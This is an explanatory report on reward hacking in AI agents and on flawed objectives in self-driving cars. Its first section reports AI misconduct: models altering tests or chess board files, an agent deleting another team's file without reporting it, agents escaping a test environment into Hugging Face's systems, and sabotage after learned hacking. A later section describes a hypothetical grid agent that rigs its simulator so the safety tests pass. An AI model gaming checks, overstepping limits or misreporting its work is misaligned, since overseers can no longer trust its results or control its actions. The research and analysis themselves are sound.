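The largest body of evidence on specification gaming now comes from language models that write code and operate computers. Developers train these models on tasks that a program can check, typically by running hidden tests on the code. A model can pass by solving the problem. It can also pass without solving it, by looking up the answer, altering the tests or exploiting a bug in the scoring.

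METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on METR's tasks by reward hacking. METR doubts that the models misunderstood the tasks, since they disavowed such strategies when asked. According to Longterm Wiki, METR found reward hacking in 1 to 2 per cent of task attempts, and OpenAI's o3 did it 43 times as often on tasks where it could see the scoring function.

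Rates rise steeply when the honest route is closed. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them. Some edited the file that stored the board. Anthropic ran a similar test with coding problems and computer tasks that have no legitimate solution, and published results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that document, gives the rates:

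| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Unwinnable chess | o1-preview: 36% (attempts) | o3: 88% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Impossible computer tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |

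More capable models cheat more often in chess but less often in Anthropic's tests. Neither comparison isolates the effect of capability, because developers also change the training tasks, the rewards and the penalties for cheating between models. A lower rate of cheating may mean that the developer fixed the objective.

Comparisons between models released around the same time have the same weakness, but they show that a highly capable model can have a low exploit rate. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2 per cent, and neither used an exploit. GPT-4o completed 79.5 per cent with an exploit rate of 0.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9 per cent.

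The safety company Gray Swan published a wider comparison in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 per cent. The test also counts some behaviour that is closer to a negative side effect. For example, one agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

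Task difficulty seems to affect cheating more than the model's general ability does. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested recent coding models on 20 hard software problems. Nearly all the models tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems and after an honest attempt had stalled. A more capable model stalls less often on a fixed set of tasks, which should reduce how often it cheats, but people then give it harder tasks.

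Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises and found that 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating. Instructions not to cheat, with warnings of automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but made four of the models cheat more.

A low rate of misbehaviour can also hide a severe case. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of the company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A weaker agent with the same objective could not have done that. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models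 to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, and that it worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. Yet Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Does learned cheating spread?

A developer can remove a single exploit that a model learns in training, but the problem is bigger if the model learns to cheat in general.

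In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained models in an environment that allowed cheating, then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3 per cent after it had learned from examples, but reached 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. Larger models and those specialised in coding were more vulnerable, which supports the view that greater capability makes reward hacking worse when the training is the same.

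The research group EleutherAI had more trouble producing the effect. In its *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit led to less hacking than expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another, and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carry it over much more readily. *Countdown-Code* did find this carry-over in a Qwen 3 model, so the details of the training probably matter as much as the model family.

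Learning to cheat on one task can also lead to worse behaviour on others. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on harmless hacks went on to hack in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight, although the models may have detected that they were being tested. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Anthropic's 2025 experiments, a model that had learned to hack realistic coding tasks committed sabotage in 12 per cent of cases. Telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable reduced the misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent. This suggests that learning to hack may make a model more dishonest elsewhere if it associates hacking with dishonesty.

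### What carries over to driving

A driving planner that outputs only a path cannot edit its scoring program or search for a hidden answer. It also has not learned from text what cheating is, so there is no obvious way for small hacks to lead to sabotage. Planners built on language models may be different.

The effect of difficulty is more likely to carry over. Training on PDMS reinforces plans that score above the average for their scene. An exploit gains little in an easy scene, where several legitimate plans score well. But when every legitimate plan scores badly, a plan that wrongly passes one of the pass-or-fail checks scores well above average, so training reinforces it. Exploits would then be concentrated in rare, difficult scenes, and a test on ordinary traffic would miss them.

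There is little direct evidence on the effect of model size. Zhu and colleagues tested two ReCogDrive planners, and the one with 8 billion parameters lost slightly less from optimisation than the one with 2 billion, both in lane keeping and in the drives with playback. One pair of planners cannot establish a trend, but this result gives no sign that a larger network hacks a driving score more.

As the merging case shows, a team that tests its reward function on a small network can't assume that a large network trained with it will behave the same way. Rates of cheating also have to be judged differently for vehicles than for language models. A coding agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs compares well with its rivals, but a taxi that exploited its reward function at the same rate would do so on eight of every thousand trips.

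### From capability to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that almost any fixed objective leads to disaster if the agent pursuing it is capable enough. Their argument covers objectives that judge an agent by outcomes, not by whether each action resembles what a person would do.

The paper compares two agents acting in ignorance, one that acts at random and one that is extremely capable and maximises an arbitrary reward function. The random agent achieves little but also breaks little, because causing great harm takes skill. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. The capable agent rearranges the world to suit its reward function, and few arrangements of the world are good for people. The paper defines a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the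 outcomes of these two agents.

In one example, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both actions, but would have to think of them first.

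The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward r\* that a safe proxy r̂ must contain:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[\, v\log_2\frac{v}{\varepsilon} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\varepsilon} \right]$$

I is measured in bits, and v is the safety threshold, on a scale where the best possible outcome scores 1. ε is the average true reward plus half its standard deviation. It is close to zero and describes how well an agent does by maximising an arbitrary reward. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. p matters because the designer does not know in advance what will be possible. If only one outcome in a million turns out to be attainable, identifying one good outcome is useless, and the proxy has to identify about a million.

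With v = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. Each time a person says which of two outcomes is better, they supply at most one bit, so that would take at least 4 billion comparisons.

The result depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that it is bad to hit one pedestrian would then reveal nothing about hitting another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into classes and all outcomes in a class are equally good. They argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

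That holds for narrow classes but not for broad ones. A car can nearly always reach its destination without hitting anyone. If all such drives were equally good, p would be close to 1 and the minimum would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4. But some of them frighten cyclists or block ambulances, so the real requirement is larger. How much larger depends on how well knowledge about one drive applies to another, which the theorem assumes without measurement. The abstract's claim that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development goes well beyond the proof.

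The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. Real training stops far short of that. Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. For some proxy and some degree of restraint, the agent does better than one acting at random. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is consistent with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but a developer cannot use it to find the peak. The four harmless cases of Pan and colleagues do not refute the main theorem, because those networks were far from the limit it describes.

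The objective stays fixed while the agent learns about the world, but developers can revise it when they see a bad result. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning of human preferences as one possible remedy. They also leave open whether the same risk applies to a trained system with frozen parameters, such as a driving planner between software updates, which no longer optimises anything explicitly. The planner's actions are also limited. It can choose a bad path but cannot rewrite its simulator, and the worst it can do on one trip is crash. Revising the objective after a crash protects the next passengers if the company recognises that the objective was the cause.

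## Have flawed objectives caused harm on public roads?

After a crash, outsiders have to work out the cause from accident reports and recall filings, which rarely mention cost functions. In the United States, most of these documents come from two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes manufacturers' recall reports.

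The documents on four well-known cases describe rules and priorities that engineers set badly, and in most of these cases the vehicle also misjudged the scene. None of the documents describes a learned system exploiting its reward.

### A rule for sorting the causes

One crash can involve several bad decisions with different causes, so the rule applies to each decision separately.

| Cause | Evidence needed |
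|---|---|
| The system exploited its objective | A trained component chose the action, and its training objective scored that action above a better one |
| Engineers set a trade-off or rule badly | The car followed a rule or priority that its engineers had chosen |
| Perception failed | The car misjudged what was there or what would happen next, and would have acted acceptably otherwise |
| Unknown | The published documents do not settle the question |

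A decision can result from both a rule and a perception error, since a rule may be reasonable only if the car detects everything correctly. Like a cost function, a hand-written rule determines how much delay or discomfort is acceptable for extra safety.

### Uber in Tempe: a second without braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the car to follow a mapped route and avoid obstacles, with a human operator ready to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

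The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

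The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act, as it did whenever avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 metres per second squared or jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. Uber had added this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the end of that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

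The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres away when the suppression began. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 miles per hour. With the higher jerk limit Uber later adopted, it would have been between 20 and 25.

Whether the delay was a reasonable precaution depended on how often the operator missed real emergencies. Suppose there are 10,000 false alarms for every 100 real emergencies. An operator who misses one of those 100 emergencies leaves the car to deal with one, compared with 34 for an operator who misses 34. The operator in Tempe spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone.

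The NTSB found that the operator's failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators contributed to it. It also found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking and reduced the crew from two people to one.

Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman, mainly because it recognised her and predicted her path. The original software therefore failed first at perception and prediction, and the badly chosen trade-off then removed a chance to reduce the harm. Uber reported no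 increase in false alarms without the suppression, although it was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

### Tesla: rolling through stop signs

Tesla's "rolling stop" feature let cars using its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software pass through all-way-stop junctions without stopping. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to have enabled the feature, the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility also had to be good, and the car had to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

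Tesla introduced a feature in October 2020 that let its cars enter junctions without stopping. NHTSA was concerned that this could raise the risk of a collision, and after two meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the feature in a recall covering 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

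The filing does not include Tesla's reason for wanting the feature, which may have been to save time or to make the car drive more like a person. This is the clearest case of engineers choosing the wrong rule, because the car broke the law exactly as they had designed it to. The conditions made a collision less likely but depended on the car's own detection. If the car failed to detect a cyclist, it would treat the junction as clear and keep rolling. A full stop gives the car and the cyclist more time to detect each other.

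A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because the same software could behave unsafely at junctions, including by failing to stop completely, as Fortune (2023) reported. The article does not identify the cause of the incomplete stops, which could have been another rule, a perception error, or training on drivers who roll through stop signs.

### Cruise: pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

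On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its cars were designed to minimise danger and disruption after a collision, often by pulling over out of traffic but in some cases by staying where they were. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

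*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and began moving again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and might have continued for 100 feet if its software had not reacted to a slipping wheel.

Cruise updated its collision detection and said that the new version would have kept the car stationary. By that account, perception failed, because the existing rules would have worked if the car had identified the collision correctly. Koopman argues that the design was also at fault. The car had recent evidence that a pedestrian had probably been struck nearby, so it should have waited for remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then.

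Waiting in the lane after a minor bump delays traffic, but moving with a person under the car can kill them, so even a small chance that someone is there could justify a short wait after every collision. Cruise estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be roughly 3 to 27 such collisions over 271 million miles, the driverless distance Waymo has since reported.

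An earlier decision by the same car is harder to classify. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car accelerated by 8 miles per hour in 2.6 seconds because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She cleared the lane, and the other driver hit her in the next one. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A planner rewarded for progress and not penalized for breaking this rule would accelerate this way, but so would one whose engineers had deliberately decided to trust the prediction. NHTSA had also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks, but the published documents do not describe how the planner weighed progress against caution.

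### Waymo: courtesy towards a stopped school bus

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm extended. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo in Atlanta that stopped for such a bus on 22 September 2025, then drove around it, close to students getting off.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, some cars waiting for a school bus wrongly concluded that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved on to clear the path.

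A simple cost function can reproduce this failure. Let q be the probability that the car is in the bus's way, I the penalty for impeding the bus, and S the penalty for passing it while it is stopped. The car drives on when

$$qI > S$$

Suppose that I is 10 and S is 3, so the car passes the bus when q is above 0.3. The car waits if the old prediction software puts q at 0.1 but passes if the new software puts it at 0.5. The penalties were wrong in both cases, but they did no visible damage until the predictions changed. Waymo has not said whether its software weighs penalties in this way. Its fix stopped the cars from prioritizing courtesy over staying put. In this example, that means making S larger than I, so the car waits whatever the value of q.

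The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and completed the update on 17 November 2025. On this account, both the prediction and the priority were wrong, and correcting either would have stopped the behaviour. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a badly weighted cost function, but the filing contains no evidence that a learned policy exploited a reward.

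The fault behind the recall may not explain every incident. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 passes since the first week of classes in August. The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault was on 22 September. By January the district's count had reached 23, and Education Week (2026) reports that the violations continued after the recall.

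The NTSB's preliminary findings on one of the later incidents point to a human error rather than a bad objective. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

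In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. The review does not mean the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

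### Too bold or too cautious?

A 2026 recall raises similar questions about how driverless cars balance progress against caution. On 20 April, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might do the same on higher-speed roads. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive when flooding was likely. The car did detect the water, but it may have underestimated the depth or given too little weight to the danger. The filing does not specify which.

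Waymo also recalled 4,488 cars after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The company took its cars off freeways while it worked on a final fix. A video from San Francisco shows a Waymo trying to get around police cars that were holding back traffic (Woodard, 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*). A car that gives too much weight to progress might do this, but so might one that fails to recognise what the police are doing.

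Cars can also cause harm by staying still. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that two Waymos kept a driver waiting at a junction for 50 minutes. In July, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

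California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The limit gives companies a reason to clear their cars sooner, but a 29-minute delay can still be disastrous for a patient. The rule could also encourage companies to make their cars move out of the way more readily. In the school-bus example, that means raising I, which could make the cars pass stopped buses again unless the companies also raise S.

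### How common are these events?

These incidents come from fleets that have driven many miles, and Waymo's injury crash rate is well below the human benchmark. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Fox Business' *Waymo to issue recall after reports of self-driving cars*. That record matters when judging the service as a whole, but it does not measure how well the cars behave around school buses, because none of the passes covered by the recall led to a collision.

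Waymo's 12 known citations came within about seven weeks, when its cars were driving roughly two million miles a week. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles involved no stopped school bus, and police do not see every violation, so a better measure would be the share of encounters in which the car passed illegally. Waymo said in late 2025 that its update had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect. People often break this law too, as the drivers of the five other vehicles that passed the bus in Austin did, but one incident is not enough to estimate their usual rate.

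In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, but its opening summary does not attribute the collision to the car's objective or any other cause.

### What companies do not disclose

The federal recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Tesla used it to list the seven conditions for a rolling stop. Waymo left it blank in both its school-bus and flooding reports, although it described how the school-bus defect occurred elsewhere on the form. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* gives the cause as "NR", meaning not reported.

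Other information is missing too. NHTSA marked the total number of school-bus incidents as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate from its review. Cruise released the technical analysis of its 2023 crash only with redactions. The company also failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. According to Cruise's summary of the outside review, the company played or tried to play the full video at meetings but did not point out what the video showed.

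Video of a car's behaviour is rarely enough to reveal its objective. If a car passes a stopped bus, an observer can infer from the simple formula above only that qI was greater than S. The car may have estimated a probability close to 1 that it was blocking the bus, which would be a prediction error. Or it may have estimated a low probability but had a very high penalty for impeding buses, which would be a flaw in the objective.

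To tell whether a flawed objective or something else caused a crash, investigators need the driving software's estimate of its surroundings at the time, the alternative plans it considered and the scores it gave them. If a neural network chose the action, they also need its training objective and evidence of how training changed its behaviour. The NTSB obtained detailed data from Uber, so the braking delay in Tempe is well documented. None of the published documents on the other cases contains a driving reward function or the scores of rejected plans. Even if reward hacking had occurred several times on public roads, outsiders might therefore find no confirmed case.

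## How can designers write or learn a better cost function?

After the incidents on public roads, companies repaired one rule or priority at a time. Designers can also change how they build the whole cost function before training. They can measure every outcome in one unit, rank objectives instead of adding them up, reduce the reward to a single main term, or learn the reward from people. Somebody still has to decide which goals matter more than others, but the methods differ in how visible that decision is.

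### Pricing outcomes in money

Knox and colleagues start from the standard textbook advice to measure the outcomes people want rather than the behaviour thought to produce them. A designer would list everyone a drive affects and how, then find a way to measure each effect.

Even progress towards the destination is hard to measure well. An obvious measure, the share of the route completed, averages 50 per cent both for a taxi that always stops exactly halfway and for one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. A passenger left halfway may be worse off than one who never got in, and Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels.

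The effects also come in different units, such as minutes, fines, injuries and frightened passengers. Knox and colleagues suggest converting them all into money, so that designers can add them up without inventing weights. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-ten-million risk of killing someone costs $1.16.

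Suppose driving briskly saves a passenger four minutes and adds exactly that risk. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the saving is worth $1.33 and driving briskly is better by 17 cents. At $15 an hour, the saving is worth $1.00 and driving cautiously is better.

Prices give designers the rough size of the weights. At $20 an hour, a death costs as much as 580,000 hours of delay, so nobody using these prices would set a collision penalty worth a fifth of a second of driving, as in the roundabout reward function. Designers still have to decide whose money counts. The passenger gains the four minutes, but a pedestrian may bear the risk. If the company values a wealthy passenger's time at $60 an hour instead of $20, its car will drive faster past the same pedestrians.

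Laws also fit this scheme badly. If the cost function penalizes running a red light only by the amount of the fine, the car will run the light when its passenger is in enough of a hurry. Adding a penalty for harm to others helps, but Knox and colleagues warn that the collision term may already include that harm.

### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

Some trade-offs should perhaps have no exchange rate. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rule r is a function that measures how badly a drive violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if

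$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-priority rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

A drive may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind a double line, the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle, no matter how many metres it drives on the wrong side.

The rules measure how badly the car violates them because it may have to break some of them. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Halving the impact speed cuts the car's kinetic energy to a quarter, so this measure rewards continued braking even when the car can no longer avoid the crash, a reward that Uber's software in Tempe lacked.

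A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle closely within its lane, or leave more room by crossing the lane boundary. If nobody has ranked clearance against lane keeping, a weighted sum would still produce an answer, but the rulebook leaves the choice open, so the engineers can see that they still have a decision to make.

The ranking itself can be wrong. In another of their examples, avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranks above avoiding collisions caused by others, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into oncoming traffic. That seems right in this case, but a car that applied the ranking strictly would accept a fatal crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a scraped bumper that was its own fault.

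The formula inside each rule also matters. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) sets out 19 driving rules and gives alternative formulas for some of them. One drive might come a metre too close to another vehicle at a single moment, while a second drive comes 20 centimetres too close at ten moments. The second drive is better if the formula counts only the worst moment (0.2 against 1), but the first is better if the formula adds up all the moments (1 against 2).

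Strictly ranking objectives causes problems in reinforcement learning, where the network's value estimates are noisy. A car may never move because it gives up all its progress for a negligible gain in clearance. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats two actions as equal on an objective if their values differ by less than a tolerance, and only then compares them on the next objective. It ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

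They tested this at simulated junctions without traffic lights, against a similar learner trained on a weighted sum of the same terms. In the densest traffic, the success rate rose from 43 to 64 per cent and the collision rate fell from 54 to 35 per cent. That is a large gain, but a car that crashes in a third of its attempts is far from usable. The result also depended heavily on the tolerance, which the designer now has to tune instead of the weights. Doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the success rate to 46 per cent, below the 50 per cent of a larger weighted-sum learner.

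### Setting a limit and letting training find the weight

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps one objective to maximise and puts limits on the others. The designer asks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J_R(π) whose expected cost J_C(π), such as collisions per trip, is no more than d. The usual method combines the two in a formula called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

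Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ according to how far the policy is from the limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where η is a step size. A policy that exceeds the limit raises the price of collisions, and one that stays below it lowers the price.

The hurried policy from the invented example at the start of this subject earned 42 points before any collision penalty and crashed on one trip in a hundred. The cautious policy earned 38 and never crashed. Let the limit be one collision per thousand trips, and let λ start at 200, the penalty that the careless designer chose. Then L is 42 − 200 × 0.009 = 40.2 for the hurried policy and 38 + 200 × 0.001 = 38.2 for the cautious one, so training picks the hurried one. With η = 50,000, the update is

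$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = 200 + 50{,}000 \times (0.01 - 0.001) = 650$$

With this penalty, the hurried policy scores 36.15 and the cautious one scores 38.65, so training switches to the cautious one. The designer did not have to guess that the penalty needed to be above 400.

If the updates continue, λ falls by 50 in each round that the car drives cautiously. Once λ drops below 400, the hurried policy returns. In the long run the car follows the hurried policy in one round out of ten, which causes exactly as many collisions as the limit permits. A limit therefore works as an allowance that the optimiser uses in full.

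Somebody must still choose the limit, but the choice is easier to discuss, because a regulator or a resident can argue about one collision per thousand trips but not about 200 points. A limit on the average still allows all the collisions to happen in one badly lit district. Training can also enforce a limit only on what can be measured. Nobody can estimate a rate as low as one serious crash per 500,000 kilometres after each update, so in practice the limit will often apply to near misses, with all the flaws of time to collision as a proxy.

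### One main reward

Adding terms to a reward function makes it harder to optimise and check. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found an example in the reward function of Roach, a popular planner for the CARLA simulator. That function rewards the car for matching a speed, position and heading that hand-written rules define as ideal. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full reward. Some cars learned to wait through the short green phase and collect the same reward at the next red light.

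CaRL's reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route covered in that step. Each p_t is normally 1 but is less than 1 while the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T = 1. The car can't earn more than 100 points for a route, so it gains nothing by circling or waiting.

Earlier researchers had found that simple rewards gave too little guidance in traffic. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this for the usual training set-up, but the order reversed when they used larger batches, meaning more simulated steps per round of learning. The figures are CARLA driving scores, averaged over five training runs:

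| Reward function | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (many added terms) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, cars trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, collecting points for position and heading. The best scores for the two rewards were close, at 34 and 38. The larger benefit is that big batches let many simulators run in parallel. Going from 10 million to 300 million steps raised CaRL's score from 31 to 64. Roach as originally designed scored 22, and a planner that imitates a rule-based driver scored 62. The rule-based driver, which had inside information about each test scenario, scored 73.

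However, CaRL's reward fails the simplest test of Knox and colleagues, because a car that crashes halfway scores about 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0 at best. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small on purpose, so that a beginner would not learn to stay put. They point out that a perfect drive gets the top score under both the reward and the benchmark, but if a car cannot drive perfectly, the reward must also rank imperfect drives sensibly. The reward also counts progress in equal steps, as in the example of the taxi that always stops halfway.

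The reward also became less simple when the researchers moved to another simulator, nuPlan. Every nuPlan test lasts 15 seconds, even if the car has finished its route, so they added a bonus for each moment without a serious infraction. CaRL scored about 91 out of 100 on nuPlan, the highest of the learned planners.

### Training with many sets of weights

A designer can train one policy for a range of cost-function weights instead of choosing the weights before training. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One network controls all the moving road users, up to 150 in each simulated world, and learns from all their experience. Each road user gets its own random weights for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, obeying red lights and so on, and the network receives those weights as an input. As a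 result, some drivers are cautious and a few will drive against traffic. An engineer can later increase the weight on obeying red lights without retraining the network.

The largest policies were trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no human driving data. A single policy then beat the specialised planners on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Driving among copies of itself, with all the weights set for safety, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the policy shared the road with copies of itself rather than with people and received the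 positions of nearby vehicles from the simulator.

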